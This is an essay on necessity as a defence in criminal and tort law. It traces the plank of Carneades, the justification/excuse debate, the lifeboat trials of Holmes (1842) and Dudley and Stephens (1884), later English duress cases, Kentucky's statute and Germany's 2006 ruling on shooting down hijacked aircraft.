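# Necessity as a defence in tort and criminal law: the lifeboat cases and the limits of justification

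## Necessity, private defence and the difference between justifying and excusing

Necessity is the defence that the accused broke the law to avoid a greater or unbearable harm, usually one arising from circumstances. Most of the offences it might cover are minor, such as speeding to a hospital or damaging property to escape a fire. The hardest cases are those in which a person escapes danger by killing someone who did nothing wrong. Courts have tried sailors for such killings, and philosophers debated them long before those trials.

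The standard ancient example is the plank of Carneades. A shipwreck leaves two men in the water with a plank that will hold only one. One man has it, and the question is whether the other may push him off. Carneades was a Greek sceptical philosopher who gave two speeches in Rome in 155 BC, the first for justice and the second against it. Cicero later wrote a speech against justice for his *Republic*, and its speaker presents it as modelled on Carneades' second speech, as Hahm (2009) notes in *Plato, Carneades, and Cicero's Philus*. The fullest ancient version of the plank example is in *The Divine Institutes*, by the later Christian writer Lactantius.

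In Carneades' version, the man on the plank is the weaker of the two, and there are no witnesses at sea. Carneades argued that a wise man will shove him off, since otherwise he will drown, and that a man who would sooner drown than use violence is just but a fool. He added the case of a soldier from a routed army who meets a wounded man on horseback and could throw him off and ride away. He had worked up to the plank from milder examples, such as a seller who keeps quiet about an infected house. He wanted to show that justice and good sense conflict, not to decide what a court should do with the survivor. Lactantius thought that Cicero never managed to answer him.

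Other writers changed the details. Cicero, in *De Officiis* (translated 1913), reports the answers of Hecaton, a Stoic. If a fool has seized the plank, a wise man may not wrest it from him, because that would be unjust. The ship's owner may not claim the plank as his property either, because the ship belongs to the passengers until it reaches the place they chartered it for. If two wise men need the same plank, one should give way to the man whose life is more valuable, for his own sake or his country's. If their lives are equally valuable, one will give way as if they had drawn lots. In the modern version that Finkelstein (2001) discusses in *Two Men on a Plank*, both men reach the plank at the same moment, so neither had it first. She asks whether two people can have equal and conflicting rights to something each needs to survive and, if so, whether each may try to push the other off.

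The case of two men and one plank already contains most of the later argument about necessity. It may matter who reached the plank first, or that the man holding it threatens nobody. If one of them has to die, there must be some way to decide which. If one man pushes the other off and survives, a court may have to decide whether to punish him and whether he owes anything to the dead man's family.

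### Necessity, private defence and duress

Lawyers distinguish necessity from two neighbouring defences by asking where the danger comes from and who is harmed by the response to it. In an example from a Canadian textbook chapter, *Self-Defence, Necessity, and Duress*, a person who breaks into a house to keep from freezing may plead necessity. The danger comes from the cold, and the loss falls on a householder who did nothing to cause it.

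Private defence is the right to use reasonable force against an unlawful threat to oneself, another person or property. Self-defence is its main form. For example, someone who hits a strangler to make him let go uses force against the person who poses the threat.

Duress is a defence that another person's threats compelled the act. In English law, the compulsion can also come from dangerous circumstances. The same chapter gives the example of a person who helps in a robbery because of death threats. The victim of the robbery is not the person who made the threats.

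The distinction between duress and self-defence decided the legal point in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Ryan* (2013). Nicole Ryan believed that her violent husband would kill or seriously injure her and their daughter. She agreed to pay a hit man $25,000 to kill him and handed over $2,000, but the hit man was an undercover police officer. The trial judge accepted her plea of duress and acquitted her. The Supreme Court held that she could not plead duress, because her husband had not threatened her in order to make her commit a crime. A person under duress gives in to a threat by committing an offence, usually against an innocent third party, whereas a person acting in self-defence uses force against the person who made the threat. The judges thought that self-defence should therefore generally be easier to plead than duress. They halted the case without ordering a new trial, partly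 because the law had been so unclear.

The distinction between duress and necessity is less clear. An English driver named Willer escaped a gang of youths by driving very slowly along a pavement, and was convicted of reckless driving after the judge refused to let the jury consider necessity. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and treated the case as one of duress. Smith (1989), in *Justification and Excuse in the Criminal Law*, points out that the youths never ordered Willer onto the pavement and, if they wanted to catch him, would have preferred him to stay off it, so he would call the defence necessity. English lawyers have settled on the name "duress of circumstances" for cases like this, but the same plea may have a different name elsewhere.

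The swimmer is in danger from the sea, and the man he would push off the plank did not cause that danger. His plea is therefore necessity, whatever its merits.

### Justification and excuse

Justifications and excuses both admit the deed and offer an explanation. John Gardner, in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, starts from the everyday question "Why did you hit him?" One answer is that he was strangling me and I had to protect myself. Another is that he had been winding me up all afternoon and I lost my temper. Someone who gives the first answer claims a justification, that the act was permissible in the circumstances. Someone who gives the second claims an excuse, conceding that the act was wrong but denying that they deserve blame or punishment for it. Gardner keeps a separate class for people who were not responsible for what they did, such as young children and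 the insane, though many writers count these defences as excuses.

Gardner describes a justified act as the right thing to do, all told, which is stronger than calling it permissible. The difference matters in the plank case because someone could think that the swimmer may save himself without thinking that he ought to, or that doing so is admirable.

Necessity is hard to classify as either a justification or an excuse. Gardner imagines a fire engine that runs a red light on its way to a fire and causes a serious accident. The driver may have acted rightly, given the emergency, or only understandably, under pressure. Legal systems might differ on this, and within one system the answer might depend on the driver's speed. Most academic writers on the distinction treat necessity as a justification, according to Smith, whereas the Supreme Court of Canada groups it with duress as an excuse.

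The distinction between justification and excuse once had practical consequences in English law. Someone who killed by misadventure was only excused and forfeited his goods, while a public hangman's killing was justified and carried no forfeiture. Parliament abolished forfeiture in 1828, and since then, as Smith explains, either defence has led to a verdict of not guilty. Judges came to use the two words interchangeably. Academic writers, many of them American, have since revived the distinction, largely because they think it affects people other than the accused.

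One supposed consequence of the distinction is that a victim may resist conduct that is merely excusable but must submit to conduct that is justifiable. Smith accepts this at the extremes. In England, where criminal responsibility begins at ten, a nine-year-old who runs at someone with a knife commits no crime, but the person he threatens may use reasonable force to survive. A prisoner, however, may not fight the jailer who locks him up on a court's orders. Between these extremes, it is disputed whether an innocent person may fight back against someone who has good reason to harm them.

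The theory also holds that outsiders may assist a justified act but not an excused one. This rule again fits the easy cases. A person who helps the jailer does nothing wrong, while an adult who hands the nine-year-old the knife and urges him on is guilty of attempted murder. But Smith thinks the rule gives badly wrong results in other cases. Two police officers shot and gravely wounded Stephen Waldorf, an innocent man whom they took for a dangerous escaped criminal, and a jury acquitted them because they had honestly believed they were in danger. If a passer-by had joined in to help them, and their mistake gave them only an excuse, the theory would make the passer-by guilty of the wounding, a result Smith calls outrageous. He would judge the helper on the facts as the helper believed them to be.

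Some theorists also hold that facts that justify an act do so even if the person who acted did not know of them, but that nobody can claim an excuse based on unknown facts. The test case is *Dadson* (1850), in which a constable named Dadson, who was guarding a copse, shot a fleeing wood thief in the leg. The judges assumed that he could lawfully wound an escaping felon, but stealing wood was a felony only for a thief with two earlier convictions. This thief had them, but Dadson did not know it, and the court convicted him. The legal scholar Glanville Williams maintained for years that the decision was wrong. Smith finds it reasonable because the justifying facts existed only by luck, and he regards the question as one of policy that no logic of justification can settle. The same problem would arise if a shipwrecked man shoved another off a plank out of spite, unaware that it was about to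 sink under them both.

The distinction also affects what an acquittal means. *Justification versus Excuse*, a textbook section, reports that those who want courts to draw it see criminal law as a crude moral compass that ought to give clear readings. Gardner observes that people who kill an abusive partner may prefer a defence that presents them as reasonable to one that presents them as ill, even where illness would be the easier plea. Smith, by contrast, warns that a court that looks only for justification may refuse a defence it should have allowed. He thinks a criminal court should ask whether everyone who kills an innocent person to save his own life deserves condemnation as a murderer, which may well get a different answer from asking whether such a killing is ever justified.

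The drafters of the Model Penal Code, an influential American model statute, doubted that they could draw sensible lines between justification and excuse, and expected the added complexity to outweigh any benefit. As Hurd describes it in *Justification and Excuse, Wrongdoing and Culpability*, the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt's view implies that American law should give up trying to separate the two systematically. Hurd set out to defend the distinction.

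### Punishment and compensation

A crime is a wrong for which the state may punish, while a tort is a civil wrong for which the victim may sue, usually for money. The same act can be both. In a civil case, Smith explains, the damage has already happened and the court decides which of two people should bear it. A criminal court decides whether to inflict a new loss on the defendant, by taking his liberty or by imposing a fine that goes to the state and does not compensate the victim.

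Criminal law and tort law can therefore give different answers about the same act. In Smith's example, Dan uses force to stop Peter, who appears to be attacking someone but is in fact acting lawfully. Under English criminal law, Dan is acquitted if his force would have been reasonable on the facts as he honestly believed them to be. Peter may still win damages because he was innocent and Dan hurt him, and the case for damages is clearer if Dan was careless. Smith finds it natural to call Dan's act "excused", because it was unlawful as a tort but is not punished as a crime. Theorists of justification and excuse usually mean a broader kind of wrongness, which no statute or civil judgment defines.

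Someone who breaks into a house to escape the cold can face two legal questions, and answering one does not settle the other. A criminal court would ask whether the intruder deserves a conviction, and a civil court would ask who should pay to repair the broken door.

### Lesser evil and liability

Calling a harmful act justified does not explain why it was permissible. Most people have a strong right against being killed or injured, so a justification has to explain what happened to that right. Philosophers commonly offer two explanations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021).

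A lesser-evil justification permits overriding a person's right because doing so prevents a substantially greater harm. The person still has the right. In the usual terminology, the act *infringes* the right, meaning that it goes against it, but does not *violate* it, because a violation is a wrongful infringement. The survival of the right explains why the harm prevented must be much greater than the harm done, and why people commonly believe that the injured person should be compensated afterwards.

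The standard illustration is the trolley case, which Judith Jarvis Thomson presented in 1985, building on a 1967 example from Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley will kill five innocent people unless a bystander diverts it down a side-track, where it will kill one workman.

A person is liable to defensive harm when force used to stop a threat does not wrong him, usually because he is responsible for the threat. Liability in this sense is separate from liability to pay damages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an attacker who sets out to kill a man because he is jealous of the man's success. The victim can survive only by throwing a grenade at the attacker. Killing the attacker saves one life and ends another, so the greater good cannot explain why it is permissible. It is permissible because the attacker has no right, in those circumstances, not to be harmed by the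 grenade. He is not entitled to complain, claim compensation or fight back. Some philosophers think he forfeited a right that he had before. Others think the right never covered people in the middle of an attack.

Killing an innocent person seems justified as the lesser evil only if it saves considerably more than one life. But if a gang tries to murder an innocent person, many people think the victim may kill several of the attackers, perhaps a great many, to stay alive.

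The plank fits neither explanation easily. One man drowns whichever of them has it, so the push does not reduce the number of deaths. The man on the plank has attacked nobody, so it is hard to see how he could have lost his right. Defending the push may require a further kind of justification. Some philosophers propose an agent-relative permission, which lets people give extra weight to their own lives or the lives of those close to them. Critics reply that such a permission is hard to limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their objection by asking why it would not allow a starving person to eat a baby. Defenders have worked out restrictions, but some of these still have surprising implications. In a lifeboat, by contrast, one death can keep several people alive, as in *Dudley and Stephens*, the English murder case of 1884.

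## The two lifeboat trials: Holmes (1842) and Dudley and Stephens (1884)

In two nineteenth-century trials, sailors who had killed to stay alive in an open boat pleaded necessity. In Philadelphia in 1842, a jury convicted a seaman of manslaughter for throwing a passenger out of an overloaded longboat. In England in 1884, judges found two men guilty of murder for killing a boy to eat him.

### The longboat of the William Brown

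The American ship *William Brown* left Liverpool for Philadelphia in March 1841 with 17 crew and 65 passengers, most of them Scottish and Irish emigrants. On the night of 19 April it struck an iceberg about 250 miles off Newfoundland. The ship had only two boats. The captain, eight crewmen and one passenger escaped in the smaller one, the jolly-boat. The first mate, Francis Rhodes, took the longboat with eight other crewmen and 32 passengers. The remaining 31 passengers went down with the ship.

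The longboat leaked from the start and was too heavy to row to shore. The next morning the captain decided to take the jolly-boat in a different direction, and told everyone in the longboat to obey the mate, Rhodes. According to Duke (1910), in *Dying for Survival on the SS William Brown, Atlantic Ocean, 1841*, Rhodes warned him that they would soon have to cast lots to decide who went overboard. The captain knew what he meant and replied, "Let it be the last resort," in Christianson's version in *Alexander Holmes Trial*.

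It rained all that Tuesday, the sea rose, and ice drifted near the boat. At about ten at night Rhodes cried out that bailing was no longer enough and told the men to go to work. They did nothing until he repeated the order. Then several seamen, including Alexander Holmes, began throwing passengers into the sea. They spared the married men and the whole crew. Quimbee's case summary *United States v. Holmes* reports that one victim, Frank Askin, asked them to wait until morning and draw lots. He fought hard before he went over. His two sisters died too, though witnesses disagreed about whether the sailors threw them out or they chose to follow him. On Wednesday morning the crew threw out two more men, who were stiff with cold. The ship *Crescent* rescued the survivors later that morning.

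Accounts differ on the number of dead, but 16 is the best-supported figure. The prosecutor used it at the trial, and the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)* gives the same total. Christianson divides it into 14 men and two women. Duke counts only 14 victims, but he leaves out the killings on Wednesday morning. Kelso's *William Brown, Sunk in the Atlantic Ocean 19th April 1841* reports that a 16-year-old boy climbed back into the boat, which would reduce the total to 15, yet the same page lists 17 people as drowned.

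### The trial of Alexander Holmes

Holmes was the only crew member the authorities could find in Philadelphia. A grand jury refused to indict him for murder, so prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, an unlawful killing without malice, under a federal act of 1790. The charge concerned only Askin's death and carried a maximum penalty of three years in prison and a $1,000 fine.

Much of the evidence about Holmes was favourable. Duke writes that he had been the last man to leave the ship and had climbed back aboard to rescue a sick girl whose mother was crying for her in the longboat. He had also given most of his clothes to the women.

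The law report, *United States v. Holmes*, records the arguments of both sides. Dallas, opening for the prosecution, said that the killing required a danger so immediate that it left no time to deliberate, and that even certain death was not enough if it still lay in the future. Even if death was certain, he argued, the crew had no right to decide alone when the killing should begin and who should die. They should have warned everyone on board and agreed on a method of selection that put them all at risk. Dallas then took what he called stronger ground, arguing that a seaman is paid to face the dangers of the sea and must protect passengers even at the cost of his life. He warned that if the jury acquitted Holmes, crews would have absolute power over thousands of ships.

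The defence lawyers, led by David Paul Brown, replied that the only fair place to try Holmes was a leaking longboat at midnight, surrounded by ice and carrying 41 freezing people. They argued that he needed only an honest and reasonable belief that death was certain. They said the prosecution's rule would have made the crew wait for the boat to sink before trying to keep it afloat. Drawing lots might suit a starving crew, they argued, but nobody had heard of sailors doing it in the dark in a sinking boat. The crew's method had kept husbands and wives together, which the defence thought more humane than leaving the choice to chance.

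The defence also argued that Holmes should be acquitted whether or not the ship's discipline still held. If it did, he had to obey the mate, who had given the order twice. If the wreck had ended that discipline, it had also ended the sailors' contract, and everyone in the boat was in a state of nature, the condition in which philosophers imagined people living before there were governments and laws. Holmes was then "no longer a sailor, but a drowning man", and he owed the passengers no more than they owed him.

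Justice Henry Baldwin of the United States Supreme Court, sitting as the trial judge, told the jury that necessity could make a killing lawful, but only when every ordinary means of self-preservation had failed and the danger was instant and overwhelming. He gave the example of two people who owe each other no special duty and who, through no fault of their own, cannot both survive. He said neither would commit a crime by saving himself in a struggle for the only means of safety.

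Baldwin said that sailors and passengers were not in that position, because a sailor must put the passengers' safety before his own, even after the ship is lost. Enough seamen had to stay aboard to handle the boat, or everyone would die, but any sailors beyond that number had no right to sacrifice passengers to save themselves. Applying the rule to the old example of the plank, he said that two sailors may struggle for it, but a sailor may not take it from a passenger.

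Baldwin knew of no statute or common-law rule on how to choose a victim. But writers agreed that a starving crew who had to kill one person to feed the others should draw lots, and he could think of no method more humane or more just. In his view, people who saw a disaster coming and had time to draw lots should do so, even if the final danger arrived suddenly. After the draw, the others could use force against a loser who resisted.

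The jury had to be satisfied that the necessity actually existed, and Holmes's belief in it was not enough. An unlawful order from the mate would not protect him either.

The jurors took about 16 hours, and came back once to say that they could not agree. They then found Holmes guilty and recommended mercy. Brown asked for a new trial, arguing that Baldwin should have told the jury that mortal danger returns everyone to a state of nature, where sailors and passengers have equal rights. The court refused. In its view, natural law was already part of the law of the land and could not be used to set that law aside.

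Baldwin sentenced Holmes to six months of solitary confinement at hard labour and a fine of $20, taking into account the months he had already spent in jail. President Tyler refused to pardon him because the court had not joined in the request, but according to the law report, the penalty was later remitted.

The jury gave no reasons. It may have thought that the boat was not in enough danger, that Holmes had failed in his duty as a sailor, or that the crew should have drawn lots. Baldwin's remarks about equals on a plank and about killing the loser of a lottery went beyond the facts of the case, since Holmes was a sailor and Askin a passenger, and nobody in the longboat had drawn lots.

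### The custom of the sea

By long-standing custom, starving sailors could eat the bodies of the dead. If there were no bodies, they could draw lots, with everyone running the same risk, and kill the loser. The legal historian Brian Simpson found that sailors and the public broadly accepted this custom. He wrote that men who had followed it could feel "a certain professional pride in a job well done".

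In one early case, around 1640, seven Englishmen were blown out to sea from the Caribbean island of St Kitts. The man who suggested drawing lots lost and agreed to die. A local judge reportedly pardoned the survivors. After a whale sank the American ship *Essex* in 1820, a young sailor named Owen Coffin lost a lottery. The captain offered to take his place, but Coffin refused, and his shipmates shot him.

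Crews often cheated when they drew lots to decide who would be killed for food. In the winter of 1765–66, the crew of the American ship *Peggy* secretly agreed to kill the one enslaved Black man on board and then held a sham lottery. In 1836, the captain of the *Francis Spaight*, an Irish ship, ordered four teenage apprentices to draw lots among themselves because they had no wives or children to support. The cook killed the loser, who was 14. The authorities seldom prosecuted such killings, and when they did, it was usually because the lottery had been rigged or never held.

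### The Mignonette

In 1884 Captain Tom Dudley was sailing an English yacht, the *Mignonette*, to Australia with two seamen, Edwin Stephens and Brooks, and a 17-year-old boy, Richard Parker. On 5 July a storm wrecked the yacht 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. The four escaped in an open boat with two one-pound tins of turnips and no water.

*The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, the law report of the case, reproduces a jury's findings on what happened next. For three days the crew had only the turnips. On the fourth day they caught a small turtle, which they finished on the twelfth, and for the next eight days they ate nothing. Their only fresh water was rain they caught in their oilskin capes.

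On the eighteenth day, Dudley and Stephens suggested to Brooks that someone should die to save the others, but Brooks disagreed. Dudley and Stephens seemed to have Parker in mind, but nobody asked him. On 24 July, Dudley proposed drawing lots. Brooks refused, nobody asked Parker, and no lots were drawn. Dudley and Stephens then talked about their families and said it would be better to kill the boy. Dudley proposed killing him if no ship was in sight by morning.

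No ship came. Dudley told Brooks to go and sleep, and signalled to both men that they had better kill Parker. Stephens agreed, but Brooks again dissented. Parker was lying in the bottom of the boat, helpless from hunger and from drinking seawater. Dudley prayed for forgiveness, told the boy that his time had come and stabbed him in the throat. All three men, including Brooks, lived on his body and blood for four days, until a passing ship picked them up, barely alive.

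They landed at Falmouth on 6 September and, according to Solicitors Journal's *Who ate the cabin boy?*, spoke openly about what had happened. Officials telegraphed their statements to London. The home secretary, Sir William Harcourt, consulted the government's two senior law officers and ordered a prosecution. Only Dudley and Stephens stood trial.

### The special verdict

Baron Huddleston, the judge who tried Dudley and Stephens at Exeter in November, suggested that the jury return a special verdict instead of the usual general verdict of guilty or not guilty. In a special verdict, the jury states the facts and leaves the judges to decide what crime, if any, those facts amount to.

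The public largely sided with the sailors, according to *How courts have viewed cannibalism*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of Simpson's history of the case, *Cannibalism and the Common Law*. A sympathetic jury might have acquitted them, and an acquittal would have produced no ruling on necessity. The legal authorities were so determined to rule out necessity as a defence to murder that they manipulated the procedure, according to the bookseller Wildy's summary of the book. Wildy's table of contents lists a chapter titled "The Devious Baron Huddleston".

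Besides telling the story, the jury made six findings that bore on necessity:

- If the men had not eaten Parker, they would probably have died of hunger before the rescue.
- Parker was much weaker than the others and would probably have died first.
- When Dudley killed him, there was no sail in sight and no reasonable prospect of rescue.
- It appeared to Dudley and Stephens that they would in all probability starve unless they ate Parker or one of themselves at once or very soon.
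- There was no appreciable chance of saving anyone except by killing someone for the others to eat.
- If it was necessary to kill somebody, it was no more necessary to kill Parker than any of the three men.

The jurors said they did not know whether this was murder and asked for the court's advice. If the court thought it was, they found both men guilty.

### The judgment

Five judges, including Huddleston, decided *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* on 9 December 1884, and Lord Coleridge, the Chief Justice, delivered the judgment of the High Court of England and Wales. He first addressed several technical objections from the defence lawyer, Collins. One was that Huddleston had never put to the jury the closing words of the verdict, which made guilt depend on the court's opinion. Coleridge replied that those words merely put the jurors' meaning in legal form, and that courts had used them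 for more than a century. He also rejected the objection that the Exeter court had no power to try a killing on the high seas, citing a statute that covered crimes by seamen from British ships.

On the main question, Coleridge began with the old legal writers. Collins had argued that their definitions of murder allowed a person to kill an innocent neighbour to survive. Coleridge concluded that when these writers said necessity justified a private killing, they nearly always meant self-defence against violence. Sir Matthew Hale, whom he considered the greatest of them, had discussed a man whose attacker will spare him only if he kills an innocent bystander. Hale wrote that such a man "ought rather to die himself than kill an innocent". Hale had also denied that hunger excused theft, and Coleridge asked what Hale would have said about murder.

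The one real authority on the other side was Francis Bacon, who had written that a drowning man who pushes another off a plank to save himself is justified. Coleridge pointed out that Bacon had cited nobody in support. He allowed that Bacon might be right in many imaginable situations, but said that if Bacon meant that anyone may kill an innocent person to save his own life, that was not the law.

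Coleridge found no help in earlier cases. Older legal writers and a medical book published in Amsterdam had mentioned the St Kitts sailors, but he thought the story almost worthless as a precedent. He agreed with the result in *Holmes* but called its reasoning "somewhat strange", because he believed the American court had wanted the people in the boat to choose a victim by ballot, whereas Baldwin had recommended drawing lots.

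Coleridge then turned from the authorities to morality. Law and morality differ, he said, but separating them completely would be disastrous, and the court would do that if it treated the temptation to murder as a full defence. He argued that people do not always have a duty to preserve their own lives. Soldiers may have to die in war, and a captain may have to die for his crew. He also asked who would judge when such a killing was necessary, and how anyone could compare the value of different lives. The defence would leave the decision to the person who stood to gain from it. The men had chosen the youngest and weakest person in the boat. Others might use the same plea to cover terrible crimes.

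Coleridge acknowledged how badly the men had suffered. He said that judges must often "set up standards we cannot reach ourselves", but that sympathy could not change the definition of murder. If the law was too harsh, the remedy was royal mercy. The judges unanimously found both men guilty.

Grove, one of the judges, sent Coleridge a further argument too late to be included in the judgment. He reasoned that if Dudley and Stephens were justified in killing Parker and no ship had come, two of the survivors could then have killed the third, and the stronger of the last two could have killed the weaker, so that three men could lawfully have been killed to give the fourth a chance to live.

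The court sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death, and the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

The decision established that a starving person who kills someone innocent for food commits murder, even if he reasonably believes that nothing else can save him. Coleridge used the language of justification and excuse almost interchangeably, at one point asking whether a "well-recognised excuse" could have "justified" the killing, and he rejected the defence under either name. He did not say when Bacon might have been right about the plank, and he set war aside. The judges also did not have to decide whether it would have mattered if Parker had consented or had lost a fair lottery. Simpson understood them to mean that all four should have starved rather than kill anyone.

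After the judgment, no crew of a British or American ship openly admitted to killing someone for food. In two suspicious cases in the 1890s, survivors said the people they had eaten had died naturally, and nobody prosecuted them. In the same decade, Norwegian authorities investigated two incidents of killing for food at sea. In one, the sailors had drawn lots, and in the other, they had stabbed two men whom they thought close to death. The authorities brought no charges in either case because they considered the killings justified by necessity.

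## The view that necessity never justifies killing an innocent person

On the strictest view of necessity, nobody may kill an innocent person to escape a danger, however many lives the killing would save. People who hold this view can accept that three survivors are a better result than none, but they deny that this permits anyone to kill a person who threatens nobody. Aristotle thought there were perhaps some acts that a person should refuse even if refusing meant death "after the most fearful sufferings", and Lyons (2013) begins his history of the question in *Slaughter of the Innocents* with this passage. Lyons reports that scholars generally agree that the law before the twentieth century offered little support for any defence to killing an innocent person, apart from blameless accident.

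Lord Coleridge's judgment in *Dudley and Stephens* is the best-known legal statement of the view. It contains several arguments, most of which support something less than an absolute rule.

### Coleridge's arguments

Coleridge's survey of the old legal writers is largely convincing as history. Hale's example of a man ordered to kill a bystander resembles the lifeboat case, since in both an innocent person dies so that someone else can live. Sir Michael Foster, whom Coleridge ranked just below Hale, used "necessity" and "self-defence" interchangeably. But the writers were less settled on whether a shipwrecked man may push another off a plank to save himself. The England and Wales High Court judgment records that East discussed the question without reaching a conclusion, and that Hawkins wrote only that the push "is said to be justifiable". The commissioners who had recently drafted a criminal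 code also declined to rule out necessity in every case.

The lack of authority was a good reason for a court to reject Dudley's plea, and any similar plea until Parliament or a higher court changed the law, but it does not explain why the law should be that way. Coleridge's inference from Hale's refusal to excuse hungry thieves is even weaker, because anyone who would let a freezing person break into a house rejects Hale's strict rule about property and needs another reason for a strict rule about killing.

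Coleridge's argument from the duty to die also drew on the soldiers of the *Birkenhead*, a troopship wrecked in 1852, who stood back while the women and children took to the boats. Such examples defeat any plea that rests on an unlimited right to preserve one's own life. Apart from the example of Christ, however, they all involve people with special duties to protect others. A captain's duty to his crew applied directly to Dudley, though Coleridge did not press the point against him. That duty would not apply to two strangers competing for a plank, and it does not answer someone who defends a killing by the number of lives it saved. A better version of the argument requires the men only to refrain from killing Parker, rather than to die for him. They would have owed the same duty to a stranger.

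The rigged lotteries on the *Peggy* and the *Francis Spaight* support Coleridge's worry about letting the killer judge whether killing is necessary. Yet someone who kills in self-defence also decides in his own favour, and a court reviews the decision afterwards. In *Holmes*, Baldwin told the jury that the danger had to be real. The risk of bias therefore justifies strict conditions, but it justifies a complete ban only if courts cannot detect abuse. That is more plausible at sea, where the killers may be the only witnesses. The objection has little force when the killer gains nothing from the death, or when everyone accepts an equal risk in a fair lottery.

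Coleridge offered strength and intellect as possible measures of a life's value to show how bad such measures would be. This defeats the claim that a victim's life was worth less than the others'. Dudley and Stephens came close to making that claim when they talked about their families before choosing the boy. But drawing lots doesn't require comparing people's worth, and neither does counting them to conclude that three deaths are worse than one.

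To rule out counting as well, Coleridge would have needed the further claim that lives cannot be added together. Lyons defends such a claim, arguing that each life is an end in itself, so nobody can treat one as a quantity that others outweigh. If that is right, it defeats every plea based on numbers. Yet Lyons himself thinks it reasonable to save the larger group when the deaths in the smaller one are an unintended side effect. Numbers therefore matter even on his account, and his objection must be to killing someone on purpose to save a larger number.

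Coleridge's remaining argument was that a ship might have come the next day or not at all, and that in either case killing Parker would have been "unnecessary and profitless". In fact, a ship came four days later, and the jury found that without Parker's body the men would probably have been dead by then. Coleridge was right, however, that they could not have known this when they killed him. As Lyons points out, they could at most have believed that killing him would improve their chances. The argument defeats this plea and others with the same gap in the evidence, but it would not defeat a plea from starving sailors who had been told by radio that a ship was a week away.

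Grove's extra argument, that the men could have gone on killing one another until one was left, is also limited. It is strong against a general right to kill in order to survive, but weaker against a rule that each killing must save more lives than it takes. Under that rule, the men could kill one of the four and later one of the remaining three, but neither of the last two could kill the other. A defender of the rule would still have to accept two killings to save two men.

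None of these arguments, as Coleridge made them, rules out every plea of necessity. An absolute rule needs the further claim that nobody has the authority to choose an innocent person to die. English judges relied on that claim a century later, in a case about duress.

### R v Howe and English reform

The defendants in *R v Howe* said that they had killed under duress. According to the case summary *R v Howe & Bannister*, Howe, 19, and Bannister, 20, were acting on the orders of an older man named Murray. They kicked and punched a naked 17-year-old after hearing that they would suffer similar treatment if they disobeyed, and another youth then strangled him. The following night, Howe and Bannister strangled a 19-year-old on Murray's orders.

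The House of Lords held in *Regina Respondent and Howe Appellant* (1987) that duress is no defence to murder, whether for the killer or for someone who helps. It relied on *Dudley and Stephens* and overruled its own 1975 decision in *Lynch*, which had allowed an accomplice to plead duress. Lord Hailsham regarded duress as necessity caused by wrongful threats, and saw no reason to excuse someone who gave in to threats but not someone who gave in to the pressure of circumstances.

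Lord Hailsham argued that a reasonable man would see that an innocent person's life is at least as valuable as his own or that of someone he loves, so he could not claim to have chosen the lesser of two evils by killing. This argument works when one life is at stake on each side, but it does not explain why someone must refuse to kill one person when a gunman threatens to shoot ten. Lord Mackay's reasoning covers that case too. He asked whether the law should ever give an individual the right to choose that one innocent person should die rather than another, and he found the idea repugnant.

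The courts have not applied the principle consistently. In *Gotts* (1992), the House of Lords extended the ban on duress as a defence from murder to attempted murder, but duress is still a defence to conspiracy to murder, as the Law Commission's *Homicide law* (2025) records. A person who agrees to a murder because of a death threat may therefore be acquitted on the ground of duress, while a person who tries to carry it out and fails cannot, even though neither has killed anyone.

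The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended in 2006 that duress become a full defence to murder. The threat would have to be of death or life-threatening harm, and the defendant would have to prove the defence. The Commission thought the law should not stigmatise a killer as a murderer if an ordinary person of reasonable fortitude might have done the same. Rogers objected that anyone who intends to kill under duress decides that one innocent life is worth more than another, and that this decision is "not theirs to make". The Commission made no recommendation on necessity because it wanted a wider review to deal with that defence, which applies to many other crimes. The government did not adopt the proposal on duress.

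The question is open again because the Law Commission is reviewing the whole law of homicide. Its consultation on the offences themselves ran from 17 June to 30 September 2026. The Commission proposed dividing murder into two degrees, with a mandatory life sentence for anyone who intends to kill, which would put Dudley in the more serious category. According to its project page, *Law of homicide* (2026), it plans to publish proposals on defences in summer 2027 and a final report in 2028. The government will then decide whether to act on them (Law Commission, *Homicide Offences*, 2026). For now, *Dudley and Stephens* and *Howe* remain good law.

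### Kentucky's exclusion of intentional homicide

Kentucky has allowed necessity as a general defence since 1975, but not for intentional killing. Under Justia's *2025 Kentucky Revised Statutes* (2025), conduct that would otherwise be a crime is justifiable if the defendant believes it necessary to avoid an imminent injury greater than the one the criminal statute is meant to prevent. The section provides no justification for "an intentional homicide". Kentucky has separate provisions on self-defence, so the exclusion does not prevent people from killing an attacker.

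The Kentucky rule avoids some of the weaknesses in Coleridge's reasoning. It applies even if a defendant shows that the danger was certain, that the lottery was fair or that he saved ten people. Juries also do not have to compare lives. Its drawback is that a defendant with a much better case than Dudley's would fare no better under this section.

The exclusion covers only *intentional* homicide, so its scope depends on what "intentional" means. If the word covers every death that a person knows his act will cause, almost no deliberate sacrifice of an innocent person could qualify for the defence. If it covers only the deaths he aims at, some killings could still be justified. Lyons favours the narrower meaning and contends that no American jurisdiction has accepted the Model Penal Code's more generous approach to homicide.

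### The hijacked-aircraft ruling

The German parliament faced the question before a case arose. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and a hijacking in Frankfurt in 2003 led to the Aviation Security Act of 2005. In the Frankfurt incident, an armed man hijacked a light aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank, but he landed peacefully. Section 14(3) of the Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to destroy human lives and if nothing else could avert the danger. The forces first had to try to warn and divert the aircraft, force it to land or fire warning shots. Only the defence minister, or a minister deputising for him, could give the order to shoot it down.

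Six people who often flew challenged the provision, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The Court held that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons to deal with a disaster of this kind. It also held that the provision violated the passengers' and crew's right to life, read together with the constitution's guarantee of human dignity.

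That guarantee forbids the state to treat a person as a mere object. The judges reasoned that people on a hijacked aircraft are defenceless and cannot influence what happens to them. The hijackers already treat them as objects. A government that shot down the aircraft would also treat them as objects, because it would decide on its own whether they lived and would kill them as a means of saving people on the ground.

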